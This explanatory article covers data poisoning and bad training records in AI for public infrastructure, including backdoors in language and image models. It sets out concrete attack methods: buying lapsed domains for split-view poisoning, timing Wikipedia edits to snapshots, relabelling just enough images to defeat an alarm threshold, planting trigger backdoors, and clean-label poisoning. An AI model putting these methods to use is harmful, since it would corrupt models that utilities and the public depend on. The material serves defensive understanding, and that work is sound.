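# Data Poisoning and Bad Training Data in AI for Public Infrastructure

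## What is data poisoning, and what counts as a bad record in infrastructure data?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training records so that a machine-learning model learns something false. A training program derives the model's rules from these records, rather than a programmer writing them, so a person who can change the records can change the rules. Utilities and transport agencies now use these models to forecast electricity demand, watch water plants for faults, grade damage to roads and bridges, and manage traffic. The training records come from sensor logs, inspection reports, photographs and maintenance files that many people and machines have produced over many years.

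A model trained on a file like that learns from any false records in it, whether or not they come from sabotage. Gauges go out of calibration, tired inspectors tick the wrong box, and some people lie on forms for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How a model learns from records

To train a model to warn that a pump is about to fail, developers collect past vibration readings and give each one a label, "healthy" or "failing". Suppose the healthy pumps read 2, 3 and 4 millimetres per second, and the failing ones 8, 9 and 10. A simple model would flag any pump that vibrates above a single cut-off. The training program tries different cut-offs and counts the mistakes each one makes. Any cut-off between 4 and 8 makes none, so the program might choose the midpoint, 6. If the data also included one false record, a reading of 7 labelled "healthy", the midpoint would move to 7.5, and the model would no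 longer flag a pump vibrating at 7.2.

Real models have thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of this model's single cut-off, but they are trained in much the same way. The program compares the model's answers with the labels, measures the error with a formula called a loss function, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

Labels can be numbers too. A demand forecaster learns from past dates and temperatures, each labeled with the megawatts customers drew. Other models use no labels. A fault detector, for example, may learn from months of readings that engineers assume to be normal, then raise an alarm at anything unusual. Those records can be bad even without labels, since a few weeks of unnoticed leakage could teach the model that leakage is normal.

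*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes how language models are trained first on huge, only partly curated collections of internet text, then on much smaller sets of instructions and answers, and finally on human ratings of the model's replies. A water company that buys such a model may never see most of its training data.

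Before a model goes into service, its developers test it on records that they held back from training. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint sheet by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, advises keeping the training and evaluation sets free of overlap. This helps developers catch a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not an error that runs through the whole archive. If the held-back pump records also contain 7s marked "healthy", the test will score the shifted cut-off as correct. Even a clean test set can miss a well-designed attack, which, as Hershkovitz points out, leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary cases high.

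*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the training stage from the deployment stage, when the model makes predictions from new, unlabeled readings. In practice the two alternate, because pumps wear, cities grow, and operators retrain their models on newer records to keep up. A record written after deployment can therefore still change the model. NSA wants new data and user feedback verified each time they enter a model, and protected in the same way as the original training set.

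### Where AI sits in an infrastructure system

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, switches and signals. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to divide OT and the office networks above it into levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, maps uses of AI to these levels.

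| Level | What is there | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators in the field | Sensors supply the readings from which models learn |
| 1 | Local controllers, the small industrial computers that run a pump or a gate | Compact pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process, including the operators' screens | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
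| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past sensor readings | Models predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
| 4–5 | Office and business networks | Language models and AI agents help with workflows; other models analyse plant and office data together, for instance to detect threats |

Most models at levels 0 to 3 predict a number or a category. Language models are used mostly in the offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant, and CISA says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agency's list includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show how common each use is.

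Japan provides examples of current and planned uses of AI in public infrastructure. MLIT's *インフラ分野のAI技術を活用した各施策について*, a list of AI projects that the country's infrastructure ministry presented in March 2026, covers water and sewer systems, roads, railway track assessment, and runway inspection with dashboard cameras. NEDO's *建設・インフラ分野でのAI活用*, from a Japanese agency that funds industrial technology, sets out plans for fault detection and deterioration forecasts on pumps and gates. In November 2025, MLIT also opened its national data platform to language models. The platform links 35 data sources, including a nationwide database of road-facility inspections.

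The levels matter because bad readings move up through them. A faulty sensor at level 0 writes its values into the historian at level 3, where a maintenance model trains on them, and an export may copy them to an office system.

At level 3, CISA describes a fictional model that uses past sensor readings and maintenance records to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The goal is to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the agency lists for a wrong prediction is replacing equipment too early, which is the less serious error. A model trained on records that falsely label failing generators as healthy errs the other way and lets a failing generator run.

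### Four kinds of bad record

A bad record is any training record that is false, mislabelled, out of place or unauthorised, whatever the motive. One archive can easily hold all four kinds described below.

Attackers plant some records to mislead a model. An intruder with access to a utility's demand history might lower the recorded peaks from past heat waves. A forecasting model trained on that history would underestimate demand in the next heat wave, and the operator would schedule too little generation. Hershkovitz describes a similar hypothetical scenario. The attacker may want the model to perform worse overall (an availability attack), give wrong results in chosen cases (a targeted attack), or malfunction only when a chosen signal appears (a backdoor).

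People also falsify records for reasons unrelated to AI. A bridge inspector who never went under the deck might copy last year's grade, or a plant operator might lower a discharge reading to stay within a permit. They mean to deceive a supervisor or a regulator, and may not know that anyone will train a model on the records. Neither CISA nor NSA gives these records a separate category. They deserve one because an authorised person wrote them to look plausible, and because they tend to err in the same direction, since people usually falsify readings to pass inspections. NSA distinguishes systematic distortion from random error, which balances out on average. A hundred lowered discharge readings would be systematic, and a model trained on them would underestimate how much the plant pollutes.

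Other bad records are honest errors. A technician files a photograph under the wrong bridge, or marks a crack as a stain. A crew replaces a pressure gauge that reported in bar with one that reports in pounds per square inch, nobody updates the database, and a steady pressure of 4 bar is logged as 58. Missing metadata (notes on a dataset's structure, purpose and method of collection) does similar damage. NSA treats it as a separate risk, because a number without its unit or location is easy to misread.

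The last kind of bad record is material that should not be in the training set even if it is true. It may be confidential. CISA identifies network diagrams, asset inventories and safety documentation as highly valuable to attackers, and warns that a model may retain short-lived process readings, in statistical form, for longer than the operator intended. It may be a duplicate. If a work-order system and a contractor's report both describe the same pump failure, that failure counts twice. NSA notes that unintended duplicates skew a model and make it worse at handling new cases, and that near-duplicates, which differ only in formatting or an abbreviation, are harder to find. Or it may be irrelevant, like readings from an operator-training simulator saved to the real plant's historian.

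It is seldom possible to tell from a record alone whether its error was deliberate. For example, an image of a cracked girder might have been labeled "sound" by an attacker, by an inspector who never examined the girder, or by one who examined it carefully and made a mistake. The training program receives the same image and label in each case, and adjusts the model's parameters in the same way. Motive still matters for working out whom to investigate, whether to expect more such records, and whether someone chose the record for its effect on the model.

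### Who calls what "poisoning"

Official sources differ on whether data poisoning must be intentional. In May 2025 NSA and its partners used "poisoned" to mean maliciously modified, and listed unintentional errors and duplicates as separate risks. In December 2025 CISA and its partners asked operators to protect their datasets from "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". All six agencies behind the May document also signed the December guidance, so the difference probably reflects loose drafting more than a disagreement. Vassilev and colleagues use the narrower sense in their glossary, where poisoning requires an adversary who interferes with training. Hershkovitz also requires intent, but extends the term to the manipulation of sources that a model consults after training.

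This reference uses "poisoning" only for deliberate acts meant to mislead a model, and "bad record" for all four kinds. If a miscalibrated gauge counted as poisoning, almost every utility would have suffered it, and a figure for "poisoning incidents" would not show how common attacks are. The broad sense is still reasonable when screening data, because a check for impossible values will catch some planted records and some mistaken ones, and the operator need not know which is which.

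### Problems that resemble poisoning

An attacker can fool a model without touching its training data. Researchers have made small changes to a stop sign that led image-recognition models to read it as a speed-limit sign. Hershkovitz cites this experiment to illustrate how a simple pattern can activate "latent poisoning", but Vassilev and colleagues class it with altered inputs, which is the better classification. Such an input is called an adversarial example, a modified sample that makes a finished model err. Cleaning the sign removes the error, whereas a poisoned model stays wrong until somebody repairs or replaces it. Backdoors combine both methods, since the attacker must corrupt the training data and later show the model the chosen signal.

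A second problem affects language models that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages in a store of documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. An organisation can update the information available to the model without retraining it, but false text in the store can also change answers as soon as the search finds it. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning", but they classify it under indirect prompt injection, which means planting text in a resource that a model will read. They cite work in which a single crafted document steered the output.

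The distinction affects how to repair the damage. Suppose someone changed a bridge's grade in an inspection database like the one on MLIT's platform. An engineer who asked a connected language model about the bridge could get the false grade the same day, and correcting the entry would fix the next answer. But if a damage-grading model had already trained on the false grade, the model would need a separate and very different repair.

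Data drift is a change over time in the data a model receives that makes its training data less representative. It involves no attacker. For example, as households install heat pumps, a demand model trained on gas-heated winters starts to miss the evening peak. NSA regards drift as natural and expected. Its rule of thumb is that slow, gradual change points to drift, while abrupt, dramatic change points to tampering. The speed of a change is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of the cause. The first cause of drift on NSA's list is a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, which happens overnight. Hershkovitz also argues that poisoned forecasts could pass for ordinary drift because their errors build up slowly.

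The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, but this can also add recent bad records to the training set. If nobody has noticed the pressure gauge that reports in the wrong unit, its first months of readings will be included.

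## How do bad records get into the training data?

A plant owns its pressure gauges and the database that stores their readings, but much of its other training data comes from outside. Contractors write some of it, members of the public submit some, and a pre-trained model has already learned from whatever its developer collected from the web. Different people can add or change records at each stage, and the people who could spot a false entry often aren't involved at that stage.

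### Sensors and the historian

Machines create most of the records at the start of the chain. A sensor takes a reading, a controller passes it on, and the historian stores it with a timestamp and a tag that identifies the instrument. Technicians also affect the record when they calibrate or replace a sensor, and administrators can edit the database or fill in missing periods.

Sensors sometimes freeze and repeat their last value. If the level sensor in a tank sticks at 3.2 metres for a week, the historian stores a week of 3.2s, and a fault detector trained on that week learns that a level that never changes is normal. Some software also fills gaps in the data with estimates, which look just like measurements once someone exports them to a spreadsheet.

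Operators have a fair chance of catching a bad reading while it is on their screens, because they are using it to run the plant. They are much less likely to catch a change to last year's readings, since no alarm depends on them any more and the next person to look at them may be a model's developer. NSA tells organisations to protect data against insiders and network intruders from the moment they take it in, and that protection has to cover copies too. Developers often train on an export from the historian, so an intruder could alter the export and leave the original alone. Comparing the two would expose the change, but someone would have to think of doing it.

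### Contractors, labelling firms and the public

More people handle inspection records. In an August 2026 draft outline of its policy for AI in infrastructure, Japan's infrastructure ministry, MLIT, explained why the sector's data is hard to learn from. Work goes from a client to a main contractor, then to subcontractors and specialist firms, so site data is scattered among companies and hard to combine. Weather, terrain and geology differ from site to site, so it is hard to collect much data under the same conditions. Most of the work is also outdoors, where unexpected things happen, and the ministry sees a high risk that training data will not match reality.

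MLIT presents these as obstacles to building good models, but they also make bad records harder to spot. An odd measurement stands out in a factory that makes the same part all day, but on a mountain road it may be a mistake or the slope may really be odd. A town engineer who wants to ask about it may find that the person who took it works for a firm three contracts removed from the town. The main contractor could send someone to check, but has little reason to repeat an inspection it has already paid for.

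Converting records from one format to another can also introduce errors. MLIT wants to move away from reports delivered mainly as PDFs, towards structured data that AI can read. It is developing a generative-AI tool, LINKS Veda, to convert its own paper and Word files into structured data, and plans to start using it around fiscal 2027. The tool could misread a figure or put it in the wrong column. People could catch the error by comparing the output with the original page, but the tool is meant to save them from going through all those pages.

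Developers often need to label photographs and video before training a model on them, and may hire a firm to do it. The firm's staff can change the labels without altering the images. Some objects are harder to label than others. For a river-patrol project, MLIT prepared training data from drone footage of nine rivers. The model became better at finding diggers, vehicles and people, but did poorly on driftwood and on rubbish such as blue tarpaulins, which are small, vary in shape and blend into the background. People labelling the footage have to pick out the same objects, so the labels may well be least reliable for the objects the model detects worst. A firm can have two people label each image and compare their answers, which catches careless mistakes but not errors in the instructions they both followed.

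Anyone with a phone can submit a report to a city's pothole-reporting app. People drop the pin on the wrong street, or ten drivers report the same hole. Residents who want their road resurfaced first could submit dozens of false reports, and a maintenance model trained on them would learn that the road fails more often than it does. The repair crew would soon discover that there was no hole, but that helps the model only if the crew's finding reaches the database and overrides the reports.

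### Shared government data and the journey of one record

Japan's national data platform brings together many infrastructure records. In November 2025 it linked 29 systems and just over 3 million items, according to MLIT's *国土交通データプラットフォームの利活用促進に向けた実証調査の公募（第２期）を開始します！* (2025), a call for partners in a trial. By August 2026 it linked 35 systems and 3.36 million items. Its sources include the road-facility inspections, reports from finished construction work, traffic surveys and ground data.

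Councils, companies and universities can apply to add data. They can link their own systems to the platform, register files with a national geospatial data centre, or use the platform's app. Applicants are asked to follow a common format and keep their data up to date, but the call does not include a test of whether individual records are true. Another group of partners will share images, video and sensor readings with one another for AI development, and put on the platform whatever they agree to make public.

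Since November 2025, language models have been able to search the platform through a Model Context Protocol server, a standard connector between models and outside data. The server gives more people an easy way to read the records but does not let them add or change any.

A hypothetical example of two bridges in a small town shows how an error might travel through such a chain. An inspector from a specialist firm finds a cracked deck on bridge A and grades it "repair soon". Bridge B is sound, and the inspector grades it correctly. Back at the office, the inspector attaches the photographs to the wrong forms, so the picture of the crack ends up with bridge B.

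The main contractor checks that every form is complete and sends the report to the town. An engineer there could notice the mismatch, but has sixty bridges to review and mostly looks at the grades, which are correct. The town approves the report and repairs the right bridge. The record goes into the national inspection database. When someone asks a language model about bridge A, it gives the right grade.

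Then a company downloads thousands of photographs and grades to train a damage-grading model. Its training data now includes a photo of a cracked deck labeled "sound" and one of a sound deck labeled "repair soon". Nobody at the company has seen either bridge. The mix-up lasted because it harmed nobody who used the record for its original purpose. Even if the town corrects the record, the company's copy will stay wrong until somebody downloads the data again.

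One swapped pair among thousands would probably make little difference. But a confusing upload form that every inspector at the firm uses could produce hundreds, all with the same kind of error.

### Two routes through the open web

Developers of large image and language models collect billions of items from the web, too many for people to check. An outsider can put false material online but cannot count on a developer collecting it. Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to make sure that false material gets into the training set.

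An attacker can get bad records into a dataset by buying expired domain names. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the curator compiled the list. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address. The dataset will still pair that address with the original caption, so "cracked concrete beam" might describe a picture of a sound one. This is called split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different things at the same address.

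Researchers checked ten datasets in August 2022 for domains that had lapsed and were for sale. At July 2023 prices, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller set of celebrity faces. Older lists are easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed, but new lists can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

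To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each and logged the requests. They served error messages instead of pictures, so they did not poison any data. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already tried it, looking for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. The only suspicious one belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In the larger dataset they checked only a sample of the altered domains, so they could have missed a small attack. Criminals use the same trick for other purposes. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites a case in which someone re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014 and used it to run card-stealing code on more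 than 40 shopping sites that still loaded files from it.

The other route is to time a false edit to Wikipedia so that it is copied before anyone removes it. Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl its live pages in bulk, so it publishes periodic snapshots for them to use. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, though about a third of the reversals that Carlini and colleagues studied took longer than an hour. If the copying software reaches a page before the false text is removed, the text stays in that snapshot for good. In 2022 the software started on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

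From these measurements they estimated that an attacker who tried every English article once could get false text into 6.5% of them. They made no edits, and said that bans and limits on editing would probably keep anyone from reaching that share. The estimates for the 35 other language editions they analysed were generally higher, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%, mainly because the timing of smaller snapshots was easier to predict.

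These numbers have since spread without their dates or caveats. NSA's 2025 guidance takes the $60, $1,000 and 6.5% figures from this study, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It also omits the warning that 6.5% would be hard to reach in practice.

Both routes have changed since the measurements. After the researchers alerted the curators, six of the datasets added a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file has changed. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind several of the largest lists, reissued its 5.5-billion-image dataset and said that comparing hashes keeps altered pictures out. This protects only users whose download software compares the hashes. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes. *Public Domain 12M*, a 2024 image dataset, avoids the problem by storing the images itself.

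Wikipedia has published its snapshots only once a month since January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page in the task tracker of the foundation that runs Wikipedia. The foundation has also built a new export system, which draws on a central table of page histories, but it has no plan to retire the older system's file of article text. Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer chances each year. The change does not look like a security fix, because the engineers who discussed it mentioned neither of the two defences that Carlini and colleagues had recommended, a random copying order and a delay for review. The 6.5% estimate applies to the old schedule, so the risk today could be higher or lower.

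### How one bad source reaches many operators

A water company is much more likely to take a model pre-trained on 400 million web images, and train it further on its own photographs of pipes, than to download that many images itself. NSA warns that bad data can compromise both the model that learns from it and any later model built on that one.

The original source of a dataset can become hard to trace. Carlini and colleagues noticed that people seldom downloaded the billion-image lists in full. Instead, developers drew smaller datasets from them and published those under new names. A company that asked its supplier about a particular list could get an honest "no", even though the supplier had used a dataset made up almost entirely of entries from that list.

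Suppose 40 utilities build crack detectors by fine-tuning the same pre-trained model, each on its own carefully checked photographs. If the model contains a backdoor, the fine-tuning may not remove it. Comparing two utilities' detectors would not be a reliable check either, since both might miss the same crack.

A vendor may also collect readings from all its customers, retrain a common model on them and send it out as an update. One plant's mislabelled pump failures could then affect the warnings at another plant, where the staff see only a new version number. Some vendors may use federated learning, in which the sites send model updates instead of raw readings. This keeps confidential data on site, but the vendor can't inspect the records behind a suspicious update.

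Synthetic data, which is generated by a computer rather than measured, can leave out faults that occur in real equipment. Because real pump failures are rare, Japan's Public Works Research Institute plans to generate realistic fault data with a digital twin, a computer simulation of the pump, and train a fault detector for drainage stations on that data. The people who build the simulation decide which faults the data includes. If they simulate worn bearings but not debris in the intake, the detector may miss a blocked pump. Testing it on more simulated faults would not reveal the gap, and the developers have few real failures to test it on.

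AI output can become training data even when nobody sets out to make synthetic data. On Japan's national highways, AI counts vehicles in roadside camera footage, and the transport ministry (MLIT) publishes counts only from sites that reach a certain accuracy. A traffic model trained on those counts will also be trained on the errors that remain. MLIT also plans to add AI to the document system that contractors and their clients share, and it envisions the AI eventually drafting the required paperwork. A busy contractor might submit a plausible draft without checking it against the site, and in the archive used to train later models, that draft would be indistinguishable from a first-hand account.

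### What access an attacker needs

Hershkovitz argues that states, criminals, competitors, insiders and people with few resources all have plausible ways to poison data, and that doing so is often easier than an ordinary cyberattack. An attacker may only need to leave false material where a future system will collect it. That is true of the open web, but an outsider who wants to change a utility's pump history still has to break in or persuade somebody to help.

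| Attacker | Access needed | What the attacker could change | Who might be affected | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A lapsed domain, a wiki account or a reporting app; a break-in for private records | Web pages and public reports | Any developer who collects the material | Website editors, repair crews, or developers who compare hashes |
| Contractor | The login and site access that come with the job | Its own reports, photographs or labels | Its clients, and others if the clients share the data | A second inspector or labeller |
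| Insider | Permission to edit the historian, the training export or the test records | Old and new records, including those used for testing | Usually one operator | A colleague who compares copies or reads the access logs |
| Vendor | Control of the pre-trained model or its updates | The training data, or the model itself | Every customer that installs the model | A customer that tests each version on its own records |

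An outsider who buys lapsed domains might affect many models, but can't choose which operators will use them or what further training those operators will do. A contractor affects far fewer models, but writes directly to the records used to train a model to recognize a failing bridge. An outsider who steals the contractor's password can write to the same records.

An insider may also be able to falsify the test records to match the training data, so that the poisoned model passes.

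A vendor seems more likely to harm its customers unknowingly, after someone deceives it or breaks into its systems, than to poison data on purpose. A vendor that wanted to sabotage its customers could just send them a bad model.

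## How can a few bad records change what a model does?

In the pump example, one false reading moved the cut-off from 6 to 7.5 because there were only six other readings and the false one was right next to the boundary. One swapped pair of bridge photographs among thousands would change a model far less. The effect of a bad record depends mostly on which other records cover the same kind of case and whether they contradict it.

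### How each record pulls on the model

A training program looks for the parameters that make the average error over all the records as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta;\, x_i, y_i)$$

Here N is the number of records, xᵢ is the input of record i (such as a photograph), and yᵢ is its label. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for all the model's parameters, and L is the loss function, applied to one record at a time. "Arg min" means the value of θ that makes the average loss smallest, and θ̂ (theta hat) is that value, the parameters of the trained model.

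Suppose a simple model has one parameter, the evening peak it predicts for every day, and its developers choose the value with the lowest total squared error on past peaks. That value is the mean of the past peaks. If all ten past peaks were 100 megawatts and somebody changes one of them to 50, the forecast drops to 95. Each record pulls the forecast towards its own value in proportion to its distance from the forecast. At 95, the false record is 45 megawatts below the forecast and the nine true records are each 5 megawatts above it, so the pulls balance.

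If the developers used the absolute difference instead of the squared one, every record would influence the forecast equally, no matter how far it was from the forecast. The best forecast would be the median, which stays at 100. An attacker would have to change at least half of the peaks to move it.

A large model learns through many small adjustments. A record that the model already predicts correctly causes almost no adjustment, but one with a false label keeps changing the model until its prediction matches that label. A model with enough parameters can often fit the false record and leave its other answers nearly unchanged.

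### Random errors and errors in one direction

Errors in different directions largely cancel out when averaged. Suppose a utility has 10,000 demand readings, and a noisy meter makes each one 10 megawatts too high or too low, with equal chance. Every reading is wrong, but their average is typically off by only about 0.1 megawatts (10 divided by the square root of 10,000). If instead nine-tenths of the readings are exact and somebody has lowered the rest by 10 megawatts, the average is 1 megawatt too low. With a million readings, the random error would shrink to about 0.01 megawatts, but lowering a tenth of them would still make the average 1 megawatt too low.

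Random labelling mistakes also cancel out, up to a point. If inspectors mislabel a random 20% of both cracked and sound girders, a model that learns the labelled frequencies will estimate an 80% chance of a crack in a cracked girder and a 20% chance in a sound one. The model is less confident than it should be, but with a 50% alarm threshold it still classifies both correctly.

Real models don't always average out the errors from wrong labels. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained small classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and gave some images random wrong labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, fell by less than one percentage point.

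Random labeling errors largely fail to cancel out when one label is rare, as "failing" or "cracked" usually is in an infrastructure archive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images of girders show cracks, and clerks flip a random 5% of the labels. They mark about 5 cracked girders "sound" and 495 sound ones "cracked", so the archive appears to hold 590 cracked girders. An estimate of crack frequency from these labels would be nearly six times the true figure, even though the clerks favored neither label.

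### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A clerk's mistakes fall wherever they happen to fall, whereas an attacker can choose records for their effect on training. Researchers write this as one problem inside another:

$$\max_{P \in B} \; S\big(\theta^{*}(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,y)\, \in\, D \cup P} L(\theta;\, x, y)$$

The part after "where" describes ordinary training. D is the set of records that the attacker leaves alone, P is the set that the attacker plants or alters, and D ∪ P contains all N training records. The developer, unaware of P, fits the model to all of these records, producing the model θ\*(P). B, for budget, is the set of choices open to the attacker, such as all the ways to relabel at most 80 images. S is the attacker's score for the trained model, and "max" means that the attacker picks the P in B that gives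 the model with the highest score.

The types of attack differ in what S measures. In an availability attack, S is the model's average error on ordinary cases. In a targeted attack, it is the error on the cases the attacker has chosen, perhaps with a penalty for damage elsewhere that might give the attack away. In a backdoor attack, it is the error on inputs that contain the trigger. An honest mistake will usually do less harm per record because nobody has picked it to maximise S.

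Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to train a new model to score each possible P. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that early attacks on simple models solved the training step exactly. That is much harder for neural networks, so researchers approximate it, and the survey describes most other poisoning methods as approximate solutions to the same problem. One such method uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a prediction would change if one training record counted for slightly more.

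An attacker may not know the model or its data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers, describes the usual workaround, which is to collect similar data, train a substitute model on it, and work out the best poison against that substitute. The same poison often works on the real model too. Some attacks need no optimisation. For example, anyone with a login could relabel the cracks at a particular joint.

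### Availability attacks

The simplest availability attack is to relabel training records at random. It is inefficient because the attacker may have to relabel a large percentage of the records, according to the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for NIST, the US standards institute. The damage also shows up in ordinary accuracy tests.

Attackers can do more damage by choosing what to corrupt. NIST describes an early attack on spam filters in which researchers filled the "spam" examples with words common in legitimate mail. The filter then blocked so much legitimate mail that it was no longer worth using. Similarly, staff would probably switch off a pump alarm that sounded every hour.

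### Targeted attacks and the relabelled joint

Suppose a bridge authority has 10,000 inspection images, of which 100 show cracks at one type of joint. An attacker relabels 80 of those 100, or 0.8% of all the images, as "sound". A model that learns the label frequencies will then estimate a 20% chance of a crack in each of the 100 images. The authority has set the alarm threshold at 50%, so the model misses the cracks in all 100.

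Suppose also that the model gets everything else right. On correctly labelled images with the same mix, it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000, an accuracy of 99%. But if the authority tests it against the altered labels, the 80 relabelled images count as correct and only the other 20 as mistakes, so the accuracy appears to be 99.8%. Breaking the result down by type of joint would help only partly, because the model would still appear to be 80% accurate on these 100 images, when its true accuracy is 0%.

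The attacker needed to relabel only 51 images, which would have left the model's estimate at 49%. With only 49 relabelled, the estimate would have been 51% and the model would have caught every crack. If the authority had set the threshold at 10%, the attacker would have needed to relabel 91 images, but the inspectors would have had more false alarms.

A real crack detector might resist the false labels better than this, because it also learns from cracks at other joints. The more alike the joints look, the more those records counteract the false labels.

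*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studied the general form of this attack, which causes errors on a natural group of cases, and found it effective on a variety of datasets and models. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places it between availability attacks, which affect everything, and attacks on a few specific inputs. The attacker needs to know little about the model, according to NIST, and the number of poisoned records needed is small and grows in proportion to the size of the group. That number also depends on which group is targeted. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that some groups within a single dataset were much easier to poison than others.

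Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, under some assumptions, no defence against such an attack is possible. The joint example suggests why. If 80 of 100 dark lines at a joint are labelled "sound" in an archive, the labels could be an attacker's work or an accurate record of a joint that tends to collect stains, and someone has to inspect the joint to find out which.

An attacker can even leave the total for every label unchanged. Suppose that 50 of 100 bridges are coastal, and that 40 of the coastal bridges and 10 of the inland ones are corroded. The attacker marks 15 corroded coastal bridges as clean and 15 clean inland bridges as corroded. The records still show 50 coastal and 50 corroded bridges, but now 25 bridges in each location are marked as corroded, so a model will learn that sea air makes no difference. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang,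 2025) proves that such changes can create or remove a link between two features while keeping the frequency of each the same. The paper demonstrates this on models that generate images, with an attacker who knew the training data. The inspector in the earlier example did the same thing by accident, on a very small scale, by swapping two bridges' photographs.

### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some training inputs and gives them all the same wrong label. Khan and Abusaqer put a small white square in the corner of some digit images and relabelled them "0". They then added the square to test images of other digits and counted how many the model classified as "0". The table compares this backdoor attack with their random relabelling.

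| Share of images poisoned | Random wrong labels: accuracy of logistic regression | Random wrong labels: accuracy of random forest | Backdoor: accuracy of logistic regression without the square | Backdoor: images with the square read as "0" by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% | – |
| 5% | 87.7% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 85.9% | 94.4% | 89.8% | 98.9% |
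| 20% | 83.0% | 94.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |

Each figure comes from a single training run and 2,000 test images, so a difference of half a point means little, but the difference between the attacks is far larger. Wrong labels barely affected the random forest, yet it classified every image with the square as "0" at all three poison rates. A model's resistance to random mistakes is therefore poor evidence that it will resist a backdoor.

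Backdoors work so well because no clean record conflicts with them. The relabelled joint still had 20 correct labels that conflicted with the 80 false ones. But none of the clean digits had a white square added to the corner, so the model could learn that the square means "0" without changing its other answers. Triggers can also be physical objects. NIST cites an experiment that used sunglasses and earrings to trigger errors in face recognition.

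### Clean-label poisoning

A second reviewer who checked the labels could catch all the attacks on images described so far. Clean-label poisoning is meant to get past that reviewer. A neural network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to classify it. In one method, the attacker makes small changes to a photograph of a sound girder until its features nearly match those of one particular cracked girder. The reviewer sees a sound girder labelled "sound" and approves it. In training, the model learns that features like these mean "sound", so it also passes the cracked girder, even though that girder's photograph is unaltered.

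According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, this kind of poisoning works best when an operator adapts a pre-trained model. That makes sense because an attacker who can download the same model can calculate the features in advance.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor with correctly labeled records, but NIST notes that these "clean-label" backdoors typically need more poisoned records. If a photograph with a trigger shows a girder that is sound, the model can label it correctly from the girder alone and never learn the trigger. Researchers have tested clean-label attacks that target specific inputs almost entirely on images, so the results are little evidence of how such attacks would work on sensor logs.

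### The 250-document study

People usually describe an attack by its poison rate, but that rate predicts the effect of some attacks better than others. It works well for the demand average, because lowering a tenth of the readings by 10 megawatts lowers the mean by 1 megawatt, whether there are ten thousand readings or a million. At the relabelled joint, the share that matters is 80 out of 100 images. Adding a million images of other structures would cut the overall poison rate to less than 0.01%, but the model might still miss every crack at that joint. For a backdoor, the poison rate might hardly matter, because the clean data doesn't teach the model how to respond to the trigger.

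Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this on large language models (LLMs) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. With three runs of every combination, they trained 72 models in total.

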